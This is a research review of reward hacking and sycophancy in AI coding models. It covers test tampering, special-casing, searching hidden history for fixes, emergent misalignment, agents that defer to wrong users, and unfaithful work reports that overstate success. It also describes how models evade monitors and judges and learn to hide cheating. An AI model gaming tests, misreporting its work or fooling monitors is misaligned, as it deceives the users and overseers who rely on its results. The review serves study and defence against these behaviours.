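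Next, the team added a behaviour monitor to the training. It logs each attempt's commands, network use, and file reads and edits, then checks them for patterns such as searching for the original pull request. Attempts that match a high-risk pattern receive a penalty. Periodically, a model-based reviewer reads a sample of recent attempts, favouring those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor, and the team adds any new tricks to the list of patterns.

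The results below are averages over SWE-bench Verified, Multilingual and Pro. A "hacked" attempt passed the tests and triggered the monitor, and a "clean" attempt passed without triggering it. The first row is the sum of the other two.

| Result | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |
| Hacked passes | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Clean passes | 40.22% | 60.53% |

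The model trained without the monitor passed the tests more often, so a developer who looked only at the pass rate would have chosen it. But about four in ten of its passes were hacked, and on SWE-bench Verified more than half were. During training without the monitor, test success stayed high while clean success fell sharply towards the end. Clean success didn't collapse when the monitor was used.

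This is strong evidence that a test reward can shift a model from legitimate work to cheating, and that a penalty can largely prevent the shift. The size of the improvement is less certain, because the monitor used in training was also used to judge which passes were clean. A trick the monitor misses counts as clean for both models, but only the model trained with the monitor was pushed towards such tricks. The regular updates to the list reduce this bias but can't rule it out. A check by a monitor not used in training would be more convincing.

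The figures also don't show which model is the better programmer. When a model copies a fix that it could have written itself, the pass still counts as hacked. If the unmonitored model had no fixes to copy, it might solve some of those tasks honestly. The 20-point rise in clean passes is therefore a valuable measure of how much more often the model worked legitimately, but not of added skill. To measure skill, the team could test both models in environments where neither can find a fix to copy.

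### How many training tasks reward wrong code

A developer can look for tasks with weak tests before training. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked a language model to write changes that pass a task's tests without solving the problem. Rajan ran each change, then compared the behaviour of those that passed with that of the reference fix.

On 22.4% of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4 produced a change that passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference fix. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8%, averaged over three runs. Both models, used as attackers, could see the start of the reference fix, which a model in training normally can't. Without that access, Sonnet 5.5's figure fell to 32.0%. All the tasks came from two projects, so the percentages may not hold for the whole benchmark.

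Some of these changes were also reasonable alternatives to the reference rather than wrong answers. Counting only differences on inputs that the problem description mentions gives rates of 8.2% for Sonnet 4, 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5, and 10.2% for Sonnet 5.5 without the reference. A percentage of "hackable" tasks therefore means little unless the report also states which attacker was used and what counted as wrong.

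When Sonnet 5.5 couldn't see the reference, 31% of its "exploits" that passed the tests were correct fixes. These attempts to cheat solved the problem by accident, because the shortest change that passes the tests is often the right one for small bugs. This may also help explain why some models trained on imperfect tests simply get better at the task.

Audits of other collections found widely varying shares of cheatable tasks. According to Rajan, another team found 323 cheatable tasks among 1,968 command-line tasks, about 16%. Rajan's own attacks succeeded on 23 of 100 sampled tasks from SWE-bench Pro V2, even though engineers had spent 404 hours repairing that benchmark. The attacks succeeded on only 1 of 67 tasks in a benchmark of scientific work.

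Estimates of how often models actually submit wrong code that passes the tests disagree even more. Rajan confirmed that 12 of 1,344 passing solutions on DeepSWE were wrong, or 0.9%. *TestJack*, an audit with a different rule for what counts as wrong, rejected 43.5% of passing attempts on the same benchmark. Rajan counted a solution as wrong only if running the code showed a difference on a stated requirement and three model reviews agreed, so the lower figure is deliberately conservative.

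Wrong solutions have also ended up in the data that developers use to fine-tune open models. Rajan examined 873 solutions that the creators of SWE-smith, a public training set, had kept because they passed the tests. A model reviewer judged 6.9% of them wrong. A second model agreed on most of these and flagged others, which gives a range of 6.4% to 10.5%. The rate was 5.4% in a similar set, R2E-Gym, and 2.3% in one from Nvidia. No person labelled these cases, so the figures depend on the models' judgement as well as on comparisons made by running the code.

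One SWE-smith solution made an exception for the exact input used in the test. Another detected the test's random numbers and returned stored answers. Training on examples like these could lead a model to cheat. The share of wrong fixes in all three sets exceeds the 1.2% share of cheats in *Countdown-Code*, but the two aren't directly comparable because a wrong fix isn't necessarily a cheat. Rajan found nine wrong fixes in Nvidia's set. Seven were incomplete or broke something else, and the other two passed because the tests checked unrelated work. Fine-tuning on such fixes teaches a model to write buggy code, but there is no evidence yet that it teaches the model to cheat on tests.

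A small audit before training can at least identify the tasks with weak tests. Before the experiment with small models described earlier, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. The tasks with the highest counts were largely those where wrong programs later earned rewards (rank correlation 0.80).

Repairing the tasks is harder than finding them. When Rajan had a model write new tests to block known exploits, 61.9% of the tests that gave a clear result rejected the reference fix. Developers can catch this mistake by running each new test on the reference fix. But some of the tests that passed this check still accepted the exploit they were meant to block, so developers need to run them on the exploit too.

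### Whether cheating spreads to other behaviour

Cheating can carry over to other coding tasks. Khalifa and colleagues found that models that had learned to cheat on number puzzles also cheated on HumanEval. Yudelson and Ivanov found a more limited effect. Their models attempted to cheat on unfamiliar tasks much more often than before training, but often tried one trick and stopped, even when an obvious alternative would have worked.

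Training can also change how openly a model cheats. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) examines the use of a model's written reasoning to catch it cheating. According to Hu and colleagues' summary, it found that penalising a model for disclosing its cheating can teach it to hide the cheating instead. Such a penalty rewards an innocent-looking account, much as a careless reviewer does. Qwen's monitor avoids part of this problem because it records commands and file changes, but a model could still learn to choose less suspicious ones.

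More seriously, cheating on tests may make a model misbehave in situations unrelated to programming. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic reported this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They described several ways of cheating to a model, either in its prompt or through synthetic documents, then trained it on Anthropic's own coding environments. The model learned to cheat, and in separate evaluations it also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' aims. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when narrow training produces broad misbehaviour.

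Yudelson and Ivanov report that three remedies worked in that study: preventing the cheating, adding varied safety training with human feedback, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. Human feedback therefore helped fix a problem that a test reward had caused.

Outside researchers have since repeated the experiment on open models, with mixed results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tested two Olmo 3 models and two GPT-OSS models. All four learned to cheat when the prompt described how, but only the Olmo models did with synthetic documents alone. The broader misbehaviour was inconsistent. The most affected models had average misalignment scores of about 4% to 6% in the runs with prompts and about 6% to 13% in the runs with documents.

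Much of the increase in the document runs came from one evaluation, in which a model working for a trading firm can falsely accuse a colleague of misconduct to expand its own role. An Olmo model with 7 billion parameters did this 65% of the time in one run and 39% in another. But this model also became slightly more misaligned when the researchers trained it with the cheats disabled, so cheating may not explain the whole increase.

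In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a clearer effect with Llama 3.3 70B. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests and gave the model hints about how to cheat. Misalignment rose at about the time a model began to cheat, and did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat. When they added a line to the training prompt saying that cheating was acceptable in this case, the model still cheated, but its misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that hadn't learned to cheat. By contrast, Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit from such prompts.

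The success of the prompt suggests that the wider harm depends on how the model interprets cheating. A model that learns to do something it regards as wrong may generalise to other wrongdoing, while a model that has permission learns only to cheat. Jose and Stastny tried to give permission in advance by fine-tuning the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described cheating as a helpful way to find flaws. The model then spoke favourably of cheating and defended this view in debate. But its stated opinion poorly predicted the effect of later training. After it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents.

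Yudelson and Ivanov found essentially no broad misalignment in either of their models. Both were capable of emergent misalignment, since fine-tuning on insecure code had produced it. Partway through training, they tried to induce it by adding a prompt that said cheating was unacceptable and a sign of a dangerous model. The model briefly cheated less, then went back to cheating, but its scores on the misalignment evaluations didn't change, which counts against the permission theory.

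The researchers suggest that training on many different tricks may have taught the models a set of techniques instead of a general character. They also think the lack of synthetic documents may have mattered, because these present "reward hacking" as a single trait that a model can associate with malice. In every experiment that found broader misbehaviour, someone had described the cheating to the model before or during training, whereas Kimi and GPT-OSS discovered it on their own. However, the experiments also differed in their models, tasks and length of training. A direct test would train copies of one model on the same cheatable tasks and describe the cheating to only some of the copies.

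## How often released coding models cheat on tests

Developers can remove some cheating before they release a model, so how often it cheats during training is a poor guide to how often the released version will. An audit gives a finished model tasks with an opportunity to cheat and counts how often it does. The result depends heavily on the type of opportunity. Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, cheated on 23%, 53% and 69% of coding tasks in three audits published between August and October 2026.

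### Searching for an existing fix

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested whether models look for a published fix even when none is available. Nine models each attempted 20 tasks three times. The tasks came from the Linux kernel, the video tool FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. Gui removed the later project history that contained the real fixes, blocked the internet and made the files read-only, so models could only study the code and propose a change. Gui therefore counted attempts to cheat, using the record of each model's commands.

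Nearly every model tried to find an existing fix or the hidden tests. Some used ordinary Git commands to look for later versions of the code, or tried to download them. Others searched Git's internal storage for deleted changes, or the rest of the machine for another copy of the source or the hidden tests. In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash recognised a benchmark and reasoned that "the fix commit may or may not be present". It searched for deleted changes, tried to reach the kernel's website and looked for a second source tree before settling on its own plan.

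Gui lists the suspicious behaviours seen on each task but gives no rates, so the counts here are tallied from those lists. Ten of the 20 tasks came from FFmpeg and LLVM. One of the ten is left out because it was a build failure, where inspecting the system is part of the job. On the other nine, two MiniMax models did something suspicious on eight tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash on five, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and MiMo-V2.6-Flash on three, and Kimi K2.7 on none. Gui lists nothing suspicious for Claude Opus 4.8 on any of the 20 tasks except the build failure. Gui tested no GPT models.

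These counts probably overstate cheating somewhat. Gui's most serious category includes listing the header files installed on the machine, which a programmer might do just to see how the code compiles. Still, more models tended to attempt cheating on harder tasks, as one would expect if models look for the answer when they get stuck.

For its software tasks, *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used 20 problems from SWE-bench Pro and gave models access to the project history and GitHub, where they could find the fixes. The prompt described each task as "a work-test for a job interview" to make clear that the model should do its own work. A language model read the record and counted a task as cheating if the tested model had deliberately looked for an existing solution, used one or tampered with the evaluation.

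| Model | Software tasks with cheating |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 10% |
| Grok 4.7 | 15% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50% |
| Kimi K3 | 53% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68% |

Finding no cheating on 20 tasks is encouraging but not conclusive, since a model that cheats on one task in ten would still have a 12% chance of not cheating on any of them. The three models that didn't cheat here also behaved worse on other tasks. GPT-6 Sol cheated every time in four of the benchmark's other nine categories, and Claude Opus 5.5 opened a planted proof in 62% of the mathematics tasks. The three models' developers may have trained specifically against copying software fixes, a trick that earlier audits had made well known.

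One of those audits seems to contradict Gui. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Rogero (2026) reports that Cursor had a model examine 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro. The model classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved a known fix. Gui found essentially no cheating by Opus 4.8. Both results could be right if Opus 4.8 copies a fix that is easy to get but doesn't search a sealed machine for one. The auditors may also have defined cheating differently, because Gui treated routine browsing of a project's full history as honest work.

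### Tests that contradict the specification

Copying a fix is cheating only if the user wanted original work. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this ambiguity in *ImpossibleBench* by creating tasks whose tests no correct program can pass. They took problems from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, and had a language model alter the tests to contradict the written specification. They told the models being tested to follow the specification, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong.

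Suppose an altered test for `second_largest` expects 8 for the list `[9, 4, 7]`. A correct function returns 7 and fails. A model can pass only by editing the test, adding a special case for that list or interfering with the comparison. Every pass therefore violates the specification, so the pass rate is the cheating rate and the ideal score is 0%.

A violation can also be accidental. If the altered test expected 5 for `[5, 5, 3]`, the buggy `sorted(xs)[-2]` would pass as long as no other test contained a tie. A second version of the benchmark makes such accidents much less likely by keeping the original test beside the altered one, so the same call would have to return both 3 and 5. Some models still passed, for example by counting how often the function had been called or by returning an object that compared equal to any string.

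*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) reports the newest rates for individual models. Ozer and Nti wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with four correct tests and one that contradicted the specification, and ran every model on every task under six conditions. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 combined attempts. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated in 65% of its attempts, Qwen3.7-Plus and Kimi K3 in 69%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 86% and Gemini 3.6 Flash in all 120. Most of the models that cheated left the test file alone and changed their own code to satisfy the bad test.

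Calling all of this cheating is a little harsh, because the prompt instructed models to follow the specification but also stated that the task would be accepted when all tests passed, without specifying which mattered more. Phan and colleagues similarly object that a model that sees a task is impossible may conclude that the task is broken and try to repair it. They repeated a chess evaluation whose prompt had asked models to beat the best chess programs, which was hopeless. When they instead asked models to demonstrate chess ability against "other players", the share of games in which GPT-6 Astra used an accessible chess engine fell from 90% to 15%, and Claude Fable 5.1's share fell from 30% to zero.

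Earlier models also cheated often on contradictory tests. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, August 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 cheated on 78–100% of *ImpossibleBench* tasks. In the original 2025 *ImpossibleBench* study, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered test, but on only 2.9% of the equivalent puzzles. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory pairs of tests, GPT-5 cheated on 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 50% and OpenAI's o3 on 49%.

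Companies also run such tests and publish the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model's hacking rate on impossible coding problems as 37.5%, compared with 45.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. With a prompt that discouraged hacking, the rates were 20.0% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6. Both models faced the same evaluation, so the comparison is fair, and it shows a modest improvement. The later drop from Claude Opus 5's high score on *ImpossibleBench* to Claude Opus 5.5's zero appears far larger, but the tasks and prompts differed. OpenAI's models did not improve similarly on contradictory tests between GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

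### What happens after a checker accepts a cheat

Coding agents often work from a shared record of earlier code and test results. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on how such a record affects cheating, fixing the design and analysis of each in advance. Each task was an *ImpossibleBench* problem with one faulty test. The instructions forbade special-casing the tests and told agents to abort if they could not complete the task as specified.

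OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, agents could open a file of their teammates' submissions. The system labelled a submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, including the faulty one. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The cheats in that experiment came from live teammates, so a problem that was unusually easy to cheat on could have raised both numbers. To address this, Vaid planted the records. Adding one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat.

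Luna's cheating rate started at 44% in teams, compared with 7% alone, because the team instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In a separate comparison, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated when they received that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that saw an empty record and did not receive it. The prospect of acceptance by a checker therefore increased cheating even before there was a cheat to copy.

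An accepted cheat shows agents a method that works and signals that it is allowed. To separate these effects, Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. They copied it much more often when it was labeled "accepted". Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. An AI reviewer that read the code approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the next agents could still see the rejected cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents shown a cheat also cheated.

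Warnings were less effective when they came after the system had accepted a cheat. After an honest teammate pointed out the faulty test, 82% of agents cheated if the system had already accepted the earlier cheat, compared with 20% if that cheat had no label. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation (70%, compared with 32%), even though the record for that problem was empty.

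Nobody retrained the models during these experiments, so the effect came from their input. Vaid expected it partly because developers train models to produce work that human evaluators prefer. But training on test results could equally teach a model to treat a checker's acceptance as the goal, and these experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### How much instructions help

Roth and colleagues ran the most systematic test of the effect of instructions. They added a folder containing the reference solution and the tests to each of 89 command-line tasks, and software logged any access to those files. Each model attempted the tasks with no added instruction and with each of four increasingly specific instructions. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the model accessed the files.

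| Model | No instruction | Avoid hacking | Avoid using leaked information | Avoid solution and test files | Don't read this folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 52.3 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

The first column probably includes some innocent behaviour, because the folder's README described the files but didn't forbid opening them. A general warning roughly halved the rate for four of the five models, and more specific instructions nearly eliminated the cheating. Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated more after the general warning and sometimes read the folder when told not to. GLM-5.2 reasoned that the strictest instruction still allowed it to run the files as long as it didn't read them.

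In Ozer and Nti's tasks, none of the seven models cheated in 280 attempts when a short addition to the prompt said that the specification took priority over a contradictory test and that reporting the conflict was an acceptable outcome. Without this addition, the five models that cheated did so in 88% of the matching attempts. Telling models that a human auditor would review every change was less reliable. It reduced Kimi K3's cheating rate from 95% to 43% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 97% to 75%, but made no clear difference to the other cheating models.

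In the 2025 *ImpossibleBench* experiments, a strict prompt cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% on puzzles with contradictory pairs of tests, but only from 66% to 54% on SWE-bench tasks. Letting GPT-5 end a SWE-bench task by asking for human help cut the rate further, from 54% to 9%. The same option reduced cheating much less in Claude Opus 4.1.

Asking models not to cheat has had mixed results. Rogero's review reprints results from a 2025 METR experiment in which a model hacked 80% of the time with the original prompt, 80% when asked not to cheat and 95% when asked to use only methods the designer had probably intended. More recent models respond better. Adding "Don't cheat!" to *CheatBench* prompts reduced GPT-6 Astra's average cheating score across all ten categories from 47% to 3% and Claude Fable 5.1's from 46% to 13%. Gemini 3.8 Flash still averaged 59%, and Muse Spark 1.3 still cheated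 on 35% of the software tasks.

So the most effective instructions tell the model how to resolve the particular conflict and give it an honest way to finish. Users can write such instructions when they know a test may be wrong, but they can't foresee every conflict, so a model's behaviour without such instructions still matters.

### How auditors detect cheating, and what they miss

Contradictory tests give the clearest evidence that code violates its specification. They miss attempts to cheat that don't pass, and they don't apply to ordinary tasks, where code may pass without cheating. The software that scores them can also make mistakes. In Vaid's first experiment, only 78% of the submissions that the automatic detector flagged were real cheats. After Vaid revised the detector, more than 99% were.

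Roth and colleagues' benchmark detects cheating through file logs. Every flag corresponds to a real access, but the logs miss any model that cheats without touching the planted files, so the rates are minimums. The logs also don't show what a model did with the information or whether it disclosed the access. For example, Claude Opus 5 once read the planted tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the task without them.

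Model judges can examine any kind of behaviour, including a model's stated reasons, but persuasive reasons can mislead them. Zhong and colleagues gave two Claude models records of known cheating. The judges caught 86–89% of it on the puzzles but only 42–65% on the larger SWE-bench tasks. In one missed case, Claude Opus 4.1 had been asked to stop a database tool from using outdated setting names. The model instead made the outdated names take priority, as the altered test required, and described this as "backward compatibility", which the judge accepted. This was a convincing error as defined earlier, except that the reviewer was a model looking specifically for cheating.

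If a judge misses half of all cheating and never flags honest work, a measured rate of 20% means a true rate of 40%. Using more judges doesn't necessarily remove the uncertainty. *ProgramBench* (2026) asked models to rebuild whole programs, gave them internet access and told them not to cheat. By majority vote, nine model judges flagged 20–36% of tasks for the three stronger models, mostly for looking up source code. But the judges disagreed on 40–57% of those models' tasks.

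Judges may be more reliable when they flag cheating than when they clear an attempt. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), researchers told three models to look for shortcuts in 1,860 command-line tasks. A judge confirmed at least one hack on 409 tasks, or 22%. The researchers checked the first 49 of these by hand and found no false positives, but they didn't report a similar check of the attempts the judge had cleared. The 22% measures how many tasks a model can cheat on when asked to, so it is weak evidence of how often models cheat unprompted.

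Asking a model about its intentions takes much less effort than any of these methods, but it is a much worse way to measure how often the model cheats. Ozer and Nti described 200 workplace dilemmas to GPT-5.6 Sol before giving it the coding tasks, and it never chose the shortcut in the dilemmas.

### Capability, training and the cause of a rate

Rogero concludes that the evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more often. Cursor found that they generally did, except for GPT models. In *ImpossibleBench*, more capable models also generally cheated more, except for Claude models. On SpecBench, another benchmark, more capable models cheated less. METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

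The studies may disagree partly because their tasks differ. Roth and colleagues found more cheating on harder tasks, while Zhong and colleagues found more on impossible versions of easier ones. A stronger model needs a shortcut less when an honest solution exists, but on an impossible task it finishes the honest part sooner and is left with the contradictory test. Stronger models may also find more opportunities to cheat. On matched tasks outside software engineering, Phan and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer planted clues than newer models did, and acted on fewer of those they found.

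The software around a model, which gives it tools and feeds results back to it, can affect how often it cheats as much as the model itself does. Averaged across the *CheatBench* categories other than sycophancy, Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 42% of tasks in its maker's own software and 97% in a general-purpose alternative. The model's training can't explain the difference, because the same model ran in both.

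Even when models are tested under the same set-up, an audit rarely identifies which reward caused the cheating, because developers seldom publish the mix of rewards they used. Gui argues that models learned to search for fixes because their training environments leaked the answers, and Xiaomi's account of its own training fits that explanation. But the recorded commands don't show what the audited models were rewarded for. It is equally hard to explain why Claude Opus 5.5 didn't cheat on contradictory tests. Anthropic might have repaired faulty training tasks, penalised special-casing, or used preference training in which reviewers favoured a model that reported a bad test.

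## How often coding agents agree with wrong instructions or overstate their work

A coding agent can please its user by going along with a mistaken instruction or by reporting that unfinished work is done. Both can leave the user with a false belief, so they are closer than test tampering to the original worry that models learn to please reviewers. Researchers have measured both in released agents and often found high rates, but many of the failures could come from ordinary mistakes or from doing as instructed.

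### When the user contradicts the repository

In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) gave coding agents small repositories and one-line instructions. In some scenarios, the user insisted on something that the repository's documentation contradicted. With `second_largest`, for example, a user might insist that the lists never contain duplicates when the documentation says they often do. Parikh counted the replies in which the agent did as the user asked without mentioning the contradiction.

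The study tested 14 set-ups: Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, and eleven models running in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. In six replies each, Claude Code, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 never went along silently, while Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash did every time.

With only six replies, an agent that went along 30% of the time would still have a 12% chance of never doing so. The six replies also appear to come from two scenarios, each run three times with the same wording. The difference between agents that never went along and those that always did is too large to be chance, but the study can't rank the agents in between or settle how much the surrounding software matters. Gemini 3.5 Flash went along in three of six replies in Gemini CLI and in all six in OpenCode, and a gap that large would arise by chance almost one time in five.

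Kimi K3 seldom deferred to a mistaken user, which is surprising because it cheated in 69% of its attempts at Ozer and Nti's tasks with contradictory tests. If a larger sample confirms this result, then how often a model cheats to satisfy bad tests is a poor guide to how often it defers to mistaken users, and vice versa.

In conversations that did not involve programming, Parikh found that newer models gave in less often to pressure, such as a user insisting that 5 × 9 = 54 or begging for a backdated doctor's note. The oldest third of 38 models gave in 43% of the time, compared with 23% for models released since mid-2025. In another test, 45 models chose between two defensible options, such as names for a cat. Adding "right?" to a suggestion made older models more likely to endorse it and newer ones less likely. Adding "maybe?" raised agreement in all 45, by an average of 19.6 points. Agreeing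 in this test isn't sycophancy, because neither option is wrong, and "maybe" also makes a suggestion easier to accept. But studies in which the user always sounds certain could miss cases where a model would agree with a hesitant user.

### Following a wrong diagnosis

Users can also be wrong about where a bug is. Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (2026), in *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*, gave five models 538 short Python programs with known bugs. Each model tried to fix each program with a correct diagnosis, with a confident diagnosis that placed the bug in the wrong part of the code, and with no diagnosis. One program crashed because it called a method `to_back()` whose name was misspelled as `to_backt()` in its definition. The wrong diagnosis placed the bug in the method that handled right turns, and Qwen3-Coder rewrote the right-turn code without fixing the typo.

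The table shows the share of programs that passed all their tests, calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Correct diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 96% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 60% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 90% | 66% |
| GLM-5 | 87% | 56% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 74% | 58% |

These gaps overstate the harm of following a wrong diagnosis, because a correct diagnosis helps the model. A fairer comparison is between a wrong diagnosis and no diagnosis, where the wrong diagnosis lowered the pass rate only for the three open models. GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6 apparently did no worse with a wrong diagnosis than with none.

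When the researchers asked each model in a separate prompt whether the misleading instruction had identified the real cause, the models usually said it had not. Jaiswal and colleagues conclude that models know an instruction is wrong and follow it anyway, which would be close to sycophancy. However, the separate prompt invited doubt about the diagnosis in a way that a request for corrected code doesn't. The models wrote their code with little or no reasoning, so they may never have assessed the diagnosis before acting on it. The researchers also scored only the code, so they couldn't measure how often an agent would question the instruction if it were free to reply.

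Allowing more reasoning didn't help, but this result is hard to interpret because reasoning and code shared a 5,000-token limit, which most models used up before writing any code.

In another experiment, GPT-5.1 Codex wrote a new misleading instruction after each attempt, and the tested model also saw a test that its last attempt had failed. The models became no more likely to recover over five rounds. The experiment used only programs that the first misleading instruction had already made worse, so it shows that such damage can persist but not how common it is.

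### Edits to code that needs none

*Your Wish Is My Commit* (Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents handle requests that are pointless rather than false, by having them refactor clean code ten times in a row. The code was 50 textbook algorithms and ten highly graded student projects, all in Java. A simulated user kept asking for more refactoring but never said what to change or why. Ideally, an agent would tidy the code once at most and then decline. Most of the measurable improvement came in the first round, while later rounds added code and made classes more dependent on one another.

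The agents made no changes to the code in only 454 of 3,000 turns, or 15%. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5, running in Codex, usually kept editing until close to the last turn. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 first left an algorithm unchanged on about the third turn on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on about the fifth. By the time a model first made no changes, it had changed 8 to 31 times as many lines as the original algorithm contained. On the much longer student projects, the changes came to 47% to 88% of the original.

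A model that stopped could start again. As the user kept asking, Opus 4.8 resumed editing the algorithms and changed more code, totaling another 6.7 times their original length, the most of any model.

Agents also seemed to edit code while stating that no edit was needed. Jiang and colleagues used a keyword detector to find such statements in the agents' reasoning and replies, and report that Opus 4.8 made edits in 71.7% of the turns it flagged on the student projects. The researchers had tuned the detector to recognise turns without edits, but across the whole study about 28% of the turns it flagged contained edits. These probably include both real contradictions and false alarms, which the published figures don't separate, so the 71.7% should be read with caution. An example of a false alarm would be an agent in a project with 16 to 34 source files reasonably writing that most of the code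 is fine and then changing one file.

The researchers designed the simulated user as a worst case. Someone who asks for refactoring ten times presumably wants something changed, so an agent that complies isn't necessarily agreeing with a false belief. When the researchers imitated an experienced developer who gave concrete directions, the agents edited even more before stopping, as one would expect if they were following instructions. They also didn't check whether the code still worked afterwards, so the study is good evidence that agents will do needless work, which someone then has to review, but it doesn't show that the edits made the code less correct.

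### What agreement costs a novice

Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, measured how much an agreeable assistant can harm the user's work. They gave 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning two programs that trained a model badly because of four planted errors. The students had 10 to 15 minutes for each program. They used a chatbot instructed to validate their ideas for one program and a chatbot without that instruction for the other. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and received a note about any misconception in the student's question. For example, a student might ask how to fix underfitting when the model was actually overfitting, meaning that it had learned its training examples too closely.

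The researchers scored the repaired programs on a scale where 0% matched the performance of the faulty program and 100% matched its performance with every planted error fixed. Students averaged 49% with the ordinary chatbot and 5% with the agreeable one. Scores varied widely, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003).

The students brought similar misconceptions to both chatbots and relied on both about equally often, but they spent much more of their time acting on bad advice with the agreeable one. One student asked a misguided question, received code that confirmed the mistaken idea, and spent several turns trying to make the irrelevant code run.

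The students nevertheless gave the two chatbots similar ratings for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment, and 17 of the 24 didn't notice that one was more agreeable. A preference reward based on these ratings would hardly have penalised or favoured the more agreeable chatbot, which left their programs no better. The similar ratings also count against the idea that users always reward agreement. However, students rated the improvement in their programs higher after using the ordinary chatbot, so asking users about the result may give a better training signal than asking them about the assistant.

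The harm would probably be smaller in everyday use. Bo and colleagues gave the system the solutions so that it could recognise misconceptions, and they encouraged the students to start from their own theories. An ordinary assistant would sometimes miss the same errors as the student, so its disagreement would be less useful. The researchers also prompted the system to be sycophantic, so the experiment measures how agreement affects users, not how models learn to agree.

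### Reports that claim too much

A user who doesn't read the code depends on the agent's account of it. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied these accounts in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, using SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. They started with cases where a user challenged a claim and the agent admitted it was wrong or unsupported, then compared the claims with the agents' logs and classified 339 of them.

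| Problem | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent wrote "Done" after 225 tests passed, but had pushed the change to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 outstanding tasks when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent presented a possible cause of silent audio as an established fact |
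| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent said a fix was in a pull request that had merged before the fix existed |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some claims had more than one problem.

The 69.3% is a share of errors that users noticed and agents admitted, so it doesn't measure how often agents overstate success. A false claim that a feature works is easier to catch than a wrong explanation, because the feature fails when the user tries it. An overly agreeable agent might also admit to mistakes it hadn't made. The comparison with the logs protects against this, and Yang and colleagues left 56 claims unclassified because the logs were inconclusive.

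In a separate random sample of 435 reports, one per session, the researchers found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them, or 37%. The developers had all agreed to publish their logs, so the rate may differ for other users.
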